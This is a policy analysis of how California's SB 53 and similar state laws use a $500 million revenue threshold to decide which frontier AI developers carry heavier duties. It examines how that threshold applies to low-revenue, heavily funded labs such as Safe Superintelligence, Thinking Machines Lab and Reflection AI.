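# Revenue, headcount and valuation as tests of which AI labs to regulate, and how they treat labs that have not yet earned much

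## What a firm-size test is for and how it can go wrong

Laws on catastrophic AI risk address rare and very large harms, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack with no person in control. California enacted SB 53, the first American state law devoted to the subject, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

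That revenue condition is a firm-size test, which is a legal condition that applies a duty only to firms above a stated level of revenue, headcount, valuation or spending. Such tests exist in nearly every field of regulation. AI has made them harder to defend, because a few AI developers (or "labs") have raised billions of dollars before earning anything. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI all did this, and a revenue or headcount test therefore put them in the same class as ordinary small businesses.

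### Why size enters the law at all

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that a statute that attached every duty to the model and none to the developer would miss much of the danger. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run a powerful model in-house to trade on the financial markets. Rules about the properties of a single model do little about any of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers with banks, where a failure of process can quickly make a sound product dangerous, and contrasted both with drug makers, whose pills do not usually become riskier after they leave the factory.

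Their argument supports regulating the firm, but it does not by itself justify regulating only big firms. Legislators and commentators have relied on three different reasons for that restriction.

The most obvious purpose of a firm-size test is to spare small firms the cost of compliance. SB 53 at first had only a condition on computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in *SB 53 (Wiener)*, its analysis of the bill as it stood that July, proposed adding a revenue condition, initially $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The newsletter essay *More on SB 53*, which criticises much of the bill, accepts that compliance programmes on this scale are expensive and that an exemption may keep the law from protecting incumbents against newcomers. American labour law similarly exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from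 certain record-keeping duties.

Legislators may also want to regulate only firms that are able to comply, which depends on staff and organisation as much as money. American workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten employees or fewer from keeping injury logs, since a firm that small may have nobody to keep them. SB 53 requires much more of developers in its upper tier, who must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, explain how they use outside assessors, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A lab with a dozen researchers would struggle to do all this well.

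Another reason for a firm-size test is that size may indicate danger. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote that SB 53's revenue limit places responsibility on those with "the most powerful and potentially highest risk systems". Similar reasoning works in banking. Federal law singles out banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, and a bank's assets are closely tied to the harm in question because a large bank that fails takes other institutions down with it. An AI developer's revenue, which measures what customers paid last year, has no such connection with the weapons or cyberattacks that SB 53 addresses. *More on SB 53* argues that a lean startup's model is no safer than an equally powerful model from a bigger company.

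Lawfare's view has some merit when the danger comes from wide use. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on, and whose failure would spread through the economy. A developer with that many users probably has high revenue. But a model could also do harm by helping a single user with a pathogen, or by escaping its developer's control even if it had no users.

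The $500 million line can therefore serve two of these purposes well and the third badly. Firms below it don't bear the cost of writing a framework, and practically every firm above it can pay for a compliance team, though some well-funded firms below it could too. But a lab with a very powerful model and no customers falls below the line, while a company with a weaker model and high revenue can fall above it. The California legislature seems to have known this. Its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, warn that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may call for further legislation. The July 2025 draft went further. It would have required the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature after finding that "less well-resourced developers" might create such risk, but it gave the Attorney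 General no power to add them to the covered group.

### A condition on the model, then a condition on the firm

SB 53 sets a condition on the model before it sets one on the firm. The model condition is based on training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train one model. This is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip. In their example, one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 10,000 of those chips a year at the same speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run cost roughly $70 million in 2024, excluding staff and all the computing done before the final run.

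Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above that line is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of the act's requirements apply only to large frontier developers. Frontier developers below the revenue line must still publish basic facts about a model when they release it, report critical safety incidents, and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk.

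Heim and Koessler also recommend two stages. Regulators would use training compute as a simple first filter, then examine the models that pass it with something more precise, such as tests of what a model can do. Each stage would bring the regulator closer to the actual risk, whereas the second stage in SB 53 measures the developer's sales. That stage applies only to firms that meet the first condition, so any lab that avoids the upper tier through low revenue has already trained, or begun to train, a model that the legislature thought large enough to watch. The version of New York's RAISE Act that awaited the governor's signature in late 2025 replaced the revenue test with a threshold of more than $100 million in compute spending, which could cover a different group of companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

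Revenue and compute are two of several quantities that a legislature might choose, and news reports often run them together:

- Revenue is what a firm earns from selling its products and services over a period, before it subtracts any costs.
- A run rate is recent revenue, often that of a single month, scaled up to a full year.
- Capital raised is the money that investors have actually paid in.
- Valuation is the price of the whole company implied by its latest share sale, stated either before the new money goes in (pre-money) or after (post-money).
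- Compute spending is what a firm has actually paid for computing capacity over a period, as distinct from what it has promised to buy.

An invented lab, Larch, shows how widely these measures can differ for one company in one year. Larch opens in January. In June investors pay $2 billion for a fifth of its shares, so its capital raised is $2 billion, its post-money valuation $10 billion and its pre-money valuation $8 billion. It sells nothing until December, when customers pay $10 million for a small early product, so its revenue for the year is $10 million and its run rate is $120 million. Over the year it spends $900 million on rented chips. The largest of these figures is a thousand times the smallest.

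### Missed labs and needlessly covered firms

Suppose Larch used those chips to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and now runs it only in-house, to speed up its own research. Under SB 53, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It does not have to publish a report on the model, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to someone outside. It also does not have to produce a risk framework or regular summaries of the risks from internal use, because only large frontier developers have those duties. Larch would report a critical safety incident to the state only after it had happened. If the rule is meant to give the state some warning beforehand, Larch is a missed lab, meaning a developer that the rule's purpose would cover but its size test leaves out.

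The opposite error is covering a firm that poses none of the risk the rule is about. Suppose a supermarket chain called Harrow has $20 billion in annual sales, and its data team has trained a small model to answer questions about deliveries. A law that applied to every AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue would require Harrow to write a catastrophic-risk framework. Many other companies could be covered in the same way. *More on SB 53* cites an industry count of around 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers.

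SB 53's compute condition excludes nearly all of them, since almost none will train a model of that size. The essay's author expects such companies to license a model from a developer and adapt it, and reads the act as placing no duty on them when they do. A commenter was less sure, because the statute counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The commenter asked why a company that fine-tunes someone else's model would not inherit the total.

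*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned of both errors. It came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The report cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may themselves look small by headcount. It added that tests based on company-wide figures could cover established firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. The working group concluded that such generic tests "seem to be generally undesirable". Three months later the legislature passed an act that included a company-wide revenue threshold and cited the report as a basis for its approach.

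Changing a revenue threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering the threshold to $5 million in a law with only a revenue condition would catch Larch, but also many firms like Harrow. Raising it would exempt the supermarkets, but also more labs. Reducing both errors at once requires a measure that separates Larch from Harrow more cleanly. Needless coverage wastes a company's money and, as Ball and Ramakrishnan stress, the time of regulators who have little technical expertise to spare, whereas failing to cover a lab may do no harm for years and then do a great deal.

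### What makes one measure better than another

Heim and Koessler listed desirable features for training compute, and the California working group gave a shorter list for thresholds in general. Five features matter most for measures of a firm.

A measure should rise and fall with what a developer's models can do. Even training compute does this only loosely. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. But Heim and Koessler accept that each link is imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy. They also describe a trade-off that is hard to avoid. The figures that are easiest to measure are often less closely related to risk, while more closely related measures, such as capability tests, take time and expertise.

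A test should also identify developers early enough, which the working group calls "determination time". A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. It learns the model's test results only after training, and the number of users later still. Annual revenue is also a late measure. A lab whose sales for 2026 passed $500 million in March would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, after nine more months of work. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute tries to shorten the delay by covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past calendar year or plans to do so in the current one.

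A firm must be able to work out whether the test covers it. Revenue meets this requirement well because every company keeps accounts. Compute is harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing that generated its synthetic training data, and whether a training run that fails and restarts counts twice. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in the other.

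A firm-size test can fail if outsiders cannot verify the result. The working group concluded from an earlier New York policy on AI that very few firms may comply if each firm alone decides whether the rules apply to it. Heim and Koessler note that the companies that rent out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. No third party is as readily available to confirm revenue, and private companies in the United States do not generally have to publish their accounts.

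Finally, a measure should be hard to manipulate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will train just under the compute line or arrange their business to stay below $500 million in revenue. Courts and regulators have long experience with companies that split in two to avoid a rule, which is presumably part of why SB 53 counts affiliates together. Delay is harder to police, because a lab with patient investors can put off selling, and doing so leaves its model as strong as before. By contrast, Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts training compute to avoid a rule generally ends up with a weaker model for a given method, which reduces the danger.

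SB 53 includes part of this list. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the act's definitions. It must consider how early a developer can determine its own status, how complex that determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. The factors do not include manipulation. The act does address capability, because it aims for its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" to follow the frontier of AI development. It aims for "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" developers, a description that fits Larch, with its $2 billion, fairly well. The department could therefore recommend a measure other than revenue within its instructions, though only the legislature can adopt one.

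## What the three labs have raised, spent, earned and released

By December 2026, Safe Superintelligence still had no product and no known revenue. Thinking Machines Lab was selling a service to developers and had released two models. Reflection AI had released one model, and whether it had any revenue was not public. The term "pre-revenue", meaning no revenue at all, therefore fits only Safe Superintelligence with any confidence. Thinking Machines Lab is better described as "low-revenue", meaning that its revenue is small compared with the capital it has raised, and Reflection AI probably is too.

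All three labs are private companies, and the figures about them vary widely in quality. The labs have announced their own models and some of their deals. Most of the financial figures come from investors, commercial databases or people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and other outlets often repeat them without the original caveats. The labs' spending, on chips or anything else, is not public.

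### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human experts in nearly every field. Investors put in $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in early 2025. A Wall Street Journal report from the time, cited by JNS in *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, put the new valuation at $30 billion, though later accounts put it at $32 billion.

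SSI had about 20 employees at that point, according to the same report, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than 1,000. Outsiders had difficulty checking this number because the company discouraged its staff from naming SSI on their LinkedIn profiles. Globes, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), reported more than 50 employees in August 2026, in offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Headcount had more than doubled in about 18 months, but the company would still look tiny on any measure based on staff. On both dates it had raised roughly $150 million per employee.

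The largest investment came from Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use. SSI announced it on 27 July 2026 and called it "substantial", but neither company disclosed the sum. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI as saying the money would "let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months". SSI did not give a starting figure in its post, so outsiders cannot convert the tenfold increase into chips or dollars. Levy's description of the company's approach may be relevant to drafting a headcount test: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer."

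Press accounts of SSI's total funding disagree:

- SiliconANGLE, in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), gave more than $7 billion on the day of the announcement, using data from PitchBook, a database of private companies. It is unclear whether that total includes the new money from Nvidia.
- Globes gave $7 billion a month later, with about $5 billion of it from Nvidia.
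- Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, gave $8 billion in October, also with $5 billion from Nvidia, and cited The Economist.

The $8 billion total best fits SSI's earlier fundraising. Its rounds in 2024 and early 2025 raised about $3 billion, whereas the figures in Globes would leave only $2 billion for all funding before Nvidia's investment. But the $8 billion total depends on an Nvidia contribution that neither company has confirmed. Globes also thought SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors, which would return much of the capital to Nvidia. The $32 billion valuation predates this deal, and the price Nvidia paid for its stake is unknown.

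In August 2026 SSI seemed about to release a model. Early that month Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides Management has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that the company's first model would come out in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just gained access to what would be the most important model release of the year, but did not name the developer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), connected the two remarks with an unverified rumour that a lab outside the top tier had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends. A day later Globes reported that the launch would come by early the following week.

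No release came then, and none had been reported by 3 December. Singh's account of the company in October mentions no model either. Some people outside SSI may have been testing one privately, as Globes suggested, but the only evidence is hints, two of them from investors who gain if others think well of the company. SSI appears to have released nothing to the public in the two and a half years after its founding.

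### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Five months later it raised $2 billion in a seed round (a company's first substantial funding) at a valuation of $12 billion. The investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street.

The lab began selling much sooner than SSI. Its first product was Tinker, a service developers use to fine-tune large language models. Press reports put the company's annual run rate above $100 million by September 2026, though the figure is unconfirmed. A single month with sales of about $8.3 million would be enough to produce that rate, whatever the company's revenue for 2026 as a whole. If the reports are even roughly right, the lab was clearly no longer pre-revenue.

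The lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on their own machines. In early November the lab announced a successor, Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion weights, or parameters. The Tribune, in *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, reported that the weights were private at first and customers could use the model only through Tinker. The company said it intended to publish the weights a week later, once outside testers had finished their safety tests.

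Reports of the next funding round show how easily a wrong figure can spread. On 3 September The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, reported in *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* that the lab was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. Other outlets repeated the $1 billion figure, including The American Bazaar the next day, in Sunil (2026), *Accel in talks to lead $1 billion funding round for Thinking Machines*. By then The Information had revised its story. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the updated figure at $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half from Nvidia, and traced the detail to Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors. Someone who used that week's news to apply a test based on capital raised could have been wrong by a factor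 of five, and could also have counted money that nobody had yet paid.

Two months later the deal was still pending. A Russian report on Business Insider's coverage, *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), described a $5 billion round, led by the venture capital firm Accel at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, that the lab expected to close in November. The lab and Accel declined to comment. No report that the round had closed had appeared by 4 December. If it closes on those terms, the lab will have a post-money valuation of $45 billion and will have raised about $7 billion in total. The last completed round, in July 2025, valued the lab at $12 billion.

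While this valuation was rising, many of the people who built the company were leaving. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported on 6 November that a third of the team had left, some for Meta. The report of Business Insider's coverage mentions only the loss of several leading engineers and attributes it to higher pay at competitors. The lab's total staff and the number of replacements it hired are unknown, so headcount may have stayed level or even grown. But investors were evidently prepared to more than triple the lab's valuation in the same period, so the two measures can hardly have moved together.

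### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in 2024. It began with tools that automate software development and publicly turned to open-weight models in 2025. The Daily Upside reports in *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* that Nvidia and others invested $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion. In March 2026 the American government brokered an agreement under which Reflection would help South Korea develop its own AI systems. The agreement could bring in revenue, but no figure for Reflection's revenue is public.

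Laskin told CNBC in April that the company was raising money at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion. His own statement is firmer evidence of the asking price than anything available for the other two labs. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was seeking $2.5 billion, a figure The Straits Times repeated in October in *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). Both The Straits Times and The Daily Upside described the round as still in talks then, and no report of its closing had appeared by early December.

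Reflection nevertheless signed two contracts for computing capacity in the summer of 2026, one with SpaceX for $6.3 billion and one with the cloud provider Nebius for $1 billion. Together they are worth more than three and a half times the $2 billion that Reflection raised in 2025. These amounts are commitments, and how much Reflection has already paid is unknown.

Reflection unveiled its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, reports that Beam has 501 billion parameters and that Reflection used as many as 10,500 Nvidia chips at once to train it. At first, only a selected group could try it while Reflection finished safety testing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line, Reflection gave Beam a score of 80.1, against 88.3 for Kimi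 K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both scores are Reflection's own figures, and it had no obvious reason to overstate a competitor's score.

Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). The lab had promised more technical details for later that month. It is unclear whether it has published a full technical report.

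By then it was somewhat uncertain whether Reflection would remain a separate company. The Financial Times reported on 10 October that Nvidia, which had already invested $800 million, was in early talks either to invest more or to buy the company. Some or all of the $800 million may be part of the $2 billion round, so adding the two could count the same money twice. Business Standard's summary, *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026), reported that an agreement could come within weeks but that the talks could also fail. Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (2026) describes another possibility, in which Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology, and so might avoid a lengthy review by regulators. Later in October, *AI #190*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, listed the story as "Nvidia to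 buy Reflection", but no report of a completed purchase had appeared by early December.

If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, Reflection would eventually be far above SB 53's revenue threshold, because the act counts affiliates' revenue together. If Nvidia only hired the staff and licensed the technology, Reflection could remain a separate company with whatever revenue it had before.

Nvidia has a stake in all three labs, so their funding is less independent than the separate announcements suggest. In November, before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, returned to the company, one investor told Newcomer, in *VC Funding Keeps Flowing*, that Nvidia's investments in such companies might drop to zero. Newcomer also found that private valuations had not yet fallen along with share prices. These doubts do not show that either pending round failed, but they are a good reason not to treat the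 reported terms as money already received.

### The three labs on 4 December 2026

In the table, "confirmed" means the company or one of its executives has publicly stated the fact. "Reported" covers figures that come from unnamed sources or that news outlets and databases give without citing a source.

| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | $7 billion to $8 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia (reported) | $2 billion, July 2025 (reported). A further $5 billion sought; closing unknown (reported) | $2 billion, 2025 (reported). A further $2.5 billion sought; closing unknown (reported) |
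| Latest valuation | $32 billion, 2025 (reported). Price of Nvidia's stake unknown | $12 billion, July 2025 (reported). $40 billion pre-money sought, November 2026 (reported) | $8 billion, 2025 (reported). $25 billion pre-money sought, April 2026 (confirmed) |
| Staff | About 20, early 2025; over 50, August 2026 (reported) | Total unknown. A third of the team gone by November 2026 (reported) | Unknown |
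| Revenue | None, July 2026 (reported) | Run rate above $100 million, September 2026 (reported). Revenue for the year unknown | Unknown |
| Compute deals | Tenfold increase planned by mid-2027, with Nvidia (confirmed). Cost unknown | Value unknown | SpaceX, $6.3 billion; Nebius, $1 billion; both summer 2026 (reported) |
| Models released | None known | Inkling, July 2026; Inkling 2 Small, November 2026, weights closed at launch (confirmed) | Beam, weights released 16 October 2026 (confirmed) |

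### Whether these labs are exceptions

Other young labs have also raised a lot of money with little or nothing to sell. Singh relates that The Economist counted 29 research-led AI startups, or "neolabs", that were founded over two years and raised $23 billion between them. Less than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, which leaves at least 19 without one. Flapping Airplanes, which works on models that need less training data, raised $1 billion in October 2026, nine months after its launch, according to UA.News in *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*. The report does not mention whether the lab has any revenue. Most neolabs have raised much less. If The Economist's count includes SSI, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection, those three raised about $12 billion of the total, and the other 26 raised an average of a little over $400 million each.

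## Annual revenue in American frontier AI laws

Money from investors does not count towards the revenue test in SB 53. The test is "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" (as reproduced by AGORA), counted together with affiliates over the preceding calendar year. New York adopted the same test in 2026 when it amended its RAISE Act, and Illinois' SB 315 uses it too. Developers therefore don't have to work out three different tests, but all three states would miss the same labs.

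### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is measured before costs are subtracted, so a lab that sold $600 million of computing services and spent $650 million providing them would exceed the revenue threshold despite losing money. SB 53 does not limit the revenue it counts to sales of AI or sales in California, and it has no rule for advance payments. Accountants usually record an advance payment as revenue only as the company delivers the service, so a customer who paid $600 million in 2026 for three years of access might add only $200 million to each year's total.

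Whether a payment counts toward a lab's revenue depends on what it buys. If a chipmaker paid a lab $1 billion for a year's use of its models, the lab would exceed the revenue threshold, whereas the same amount paid for shares would leave its revenue unchanged. A backer who wanted to keep a lab in the lower tier could therefore buy shares instead.

An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, directly or through other companies. An investor that holds a stake without control is not an affiliate. Nvidia has invested in all three labs, but its own sales are irrelevant unless it controls one of them, and press reports of its investments do not suggest that it does. The act does not define "control", so lawyers could argue over whether a very large stake combined with a chip contract qualifies.

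The act's wording leaves open when a buyer's revenue would start to count after an outright purchase. Suppose Nvidia bought Reflection AI in February 2027. Nvidia would then be an affiliate, and its 2026 revenue might put Reflection in the upper tier at once. But one could also read the act as combining the two companies' revenue only from the day of the purchase, which would keep Reflection in the lower tier until January 2028. The first reading fits the purpose of the affiliate rule better.

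The calendar-year rule keeps every new independent lab out of the upper tier in the year it opens. A lab that opens in January 2027 has no revenue for 2026, so it cannot enter the upper tier before January 2028, whatever it builds or sells in the meantime. A lab whose revenue fell from $600 million in 2026 to $400 million in 2027 would leave the upper tier at the start of 2028, even if it had just trained its most powerful model.

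### How the line reached $500 million

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law of this kind, applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted his veto message in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53. He objected that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He was writing about model size, but his objection applies at least as well to an exemption based on company size.

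The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the $100 million revenue condition to SB 53 in July 2025, partly to spare startups. It also cited the governor's working group, which had concluded that a compute threshold may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve closer scrutiny. The committee responded by making revenue a second condition, although the working group's report advised against tests of that kind.

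The $100 million figure came from the industry. The committee noted that Anthropic had used it in a proposal for transparency rules, which the company published nine days before the hearing.

The same amendments deleted a finding that the 10^26 compute threshold captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If that finding was correct, no poorly funded startups were above the threshold for a revenue condition to protect. A startup above it could still have plenty of money but little or no revenue, and the new condition would treat that startup as small even though it was highly resourced by the deleted finding's standard.

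The July wording differed from the final act in two other ways. It counted only the developer's own revenue, not that of its affiliates. It also had a single tier, so a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties under the bill.

By 2 September the figure was $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the bill for the full Assembly. Nine days later the committee listed the increase among changes intended "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that were to begin in 2030. The committee gave no reason for choosing $500 million over any other figure above $100 million. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, may not be able to give one either. San Francisco Public Press reported that he could not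 recall key details of the last-minute changes when it interviewed him that November, although the outlet seems to have been interested mainly in the whistleblower provisions.

By then the bill had two tiers, which the committee described as a way to place stricter transparency duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping a baseline for everyone above the compute threshold. The September bill was therefore stricter on labs with no revenue, which the July version would have exempted completely. The higher revenue threshold helped only frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

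New York's amendment replaced the state's test of spending on compute with a test of revenue. This benefits labs with no customers, which could have been regulated under the earlier test but cannot meet the new one.

### What a lab below the line escapes

A developer that meets SB 53's compute condition has the duties in the left-hand column, whatever its revenue. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it also has the duties in the right-hand column.

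| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|
| No duty to have a written safety framework | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; review it every year; publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Publish basic facts about a new model when deploying it: website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
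| No duty to report on risks from internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No further reporting duty |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make no such statement about compliance with the framework |
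| Do not silence or punish employees who report serious danger or violations; tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly briefings for officers and directors |
| No civil penalty for breaking the reporting rules | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek |

As the last row shows, SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, which greatly weakens the duties in the left-hand column. A small developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the act sets no fine for this or any other breach of the lower tier's public reporting duties. The act leaves other laws in force, and the Attorney General might find one to use.

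Employees may have more power over a small lab than the state does. A safety employee can sue a frontier developer in either tier for retaliation, and the court can order the developer to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way otherwise. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab of 50 researchers may not have given anyone that job, in which case its staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

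The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. The July draft made any unauthorised access to a model's weights a reportable incident, but in the final act a theft of weights counts under that heading only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A foreign government could steal a lab's best model, and the lab might not have to report it to the state until someone was hurt. The same is true of a large developer, except that it must already have published its practices for protecting unreleased weights.

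Publishing the basic facts about a model is easy. Most of them appear in an ordinary launch announcement, and under the act, developers can use a model card, the document they often publish to describe a new model, instead of a separate report.

### The revenue test applied to the three labs

The revenue condition affects these labs only if they have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that all three have.

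Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised $7 billion to $8 billion but has no known revenue for 2025 or 2026, so it would stay in the lower tier until at least the end of 2027, unless a company with large sales took control of it. It has released nothing, so it would not have to publish even basic facts about a model. Private testing would not necessarily change this, because the act does not treat access as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If investors and others were trying out one of the company's models in August 2026, as the rumours suggested, its duties would have depended on why they had access. The company would have no routine reports to file.

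Press reports put Thinking Machines Lab's run rate above $100 million in September 2026, but this would not have met the test that California abandoned at the time. The July draft also used revenue from the preceding calendar year, which was 2025. Sales made in 2026 could not have counted until 1 January 2027.

Even then, the September run rate would not show that the lab had earned $100 million over the year. If its monthly sales rose in equal steps from nothing in January to $8.3 million in September, a run rate of $100 million, it would have sold about $37.5 million by the end of September. At the same pace of growth, it would sell about $69 million in all of 2026. To reach $100 million, it would have to sell nearly $21 million a month from October to December, two and a half times its September sales. To reach the $500 million in the final act, it would have to sell about $154 million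 a month, more than 18 times its September sales.

The lab's actual monthly sales are not public, and a different pattern would give different totals. But even if it had made $8.3 million in every month of the year, its revenue would have been only one fifth of the act's threshold. Under the July draft, a run rate just above $100 million throughout 2027 would have made the lab a "large developer" in 2028, whereas under the final act it would remain in the lower tier.

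Reflection AI's revenue is unknown. Its compute contracts with SpaceX and Nebius, worth $7.3 billion together, are costs to Reflection and will count as revenue for those companies. Its agreement to help South Korea develop AI could bring in sales, but Reflection would need more than $500 million from all its customers in a single calendar year to meet the revenue threshold. It raised four times that amount from investors in 2025.

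In late 2026, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab each held back the weights of a new model until they had finished safety tests. SB 53 does not require developers in its lower tier to run such tests, publish the results or disclose who carried them out. An upper-tier developer would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model.

### Whether sales are a sensible dividing line

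Under a revenue test, a lab can add up its previous year's sales by early January and know which duties it will have until December. A test based on a model's capabilities could change the lab's duties halfway through a project. Because the revenue test relies on the previous year's sales, it also gives a late warning of danger.

The state has a harder time checking a lab's revenue. SB 53 has no register of frontier developers and does not require them to declare their revenue or tier, so a private lab in effect classifies itself. That hardly matters for Safe Superintelligence, which nobody thinks has $500 million in sales, but it could matter for a lab with $450 million or $550 million.

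Supporters also argued that small firms are less of a concern. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, Anthropic praised the bill for exempting smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not carry unnecessary burdens. Small companies in general are surely less likely to develop such models, but the revenue test applies only to developers that have already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's point therefore supports the compute condition much better than the revenue condition. In the act's findings, the legislature also says it wants to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test spares smaller companies at the frontier too.

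The argument about cost is stronger, though it depends on how much money a company has. If compliance with the upper tier cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company exactly at the revenue threshold, but little more than 0.1 per cent of the capital SSI has reportedly raised. Financially, SSI could bear the cost more easily. Staff time is a better reason for leniency towards a lab of about 50 people, but a revenue test does not measure staff time or available capital.

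In *More on SB 53*, Neil Chilson accepts the practical case for what he calls the "small developer carveout" but thinks it contradicts the act's concern with powerful models. He believes that the risks are small and that the act's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of any size. Because his argument is about consistency, one could accept it and conclude either that small labs should have more duties or that large ones should have fewer.

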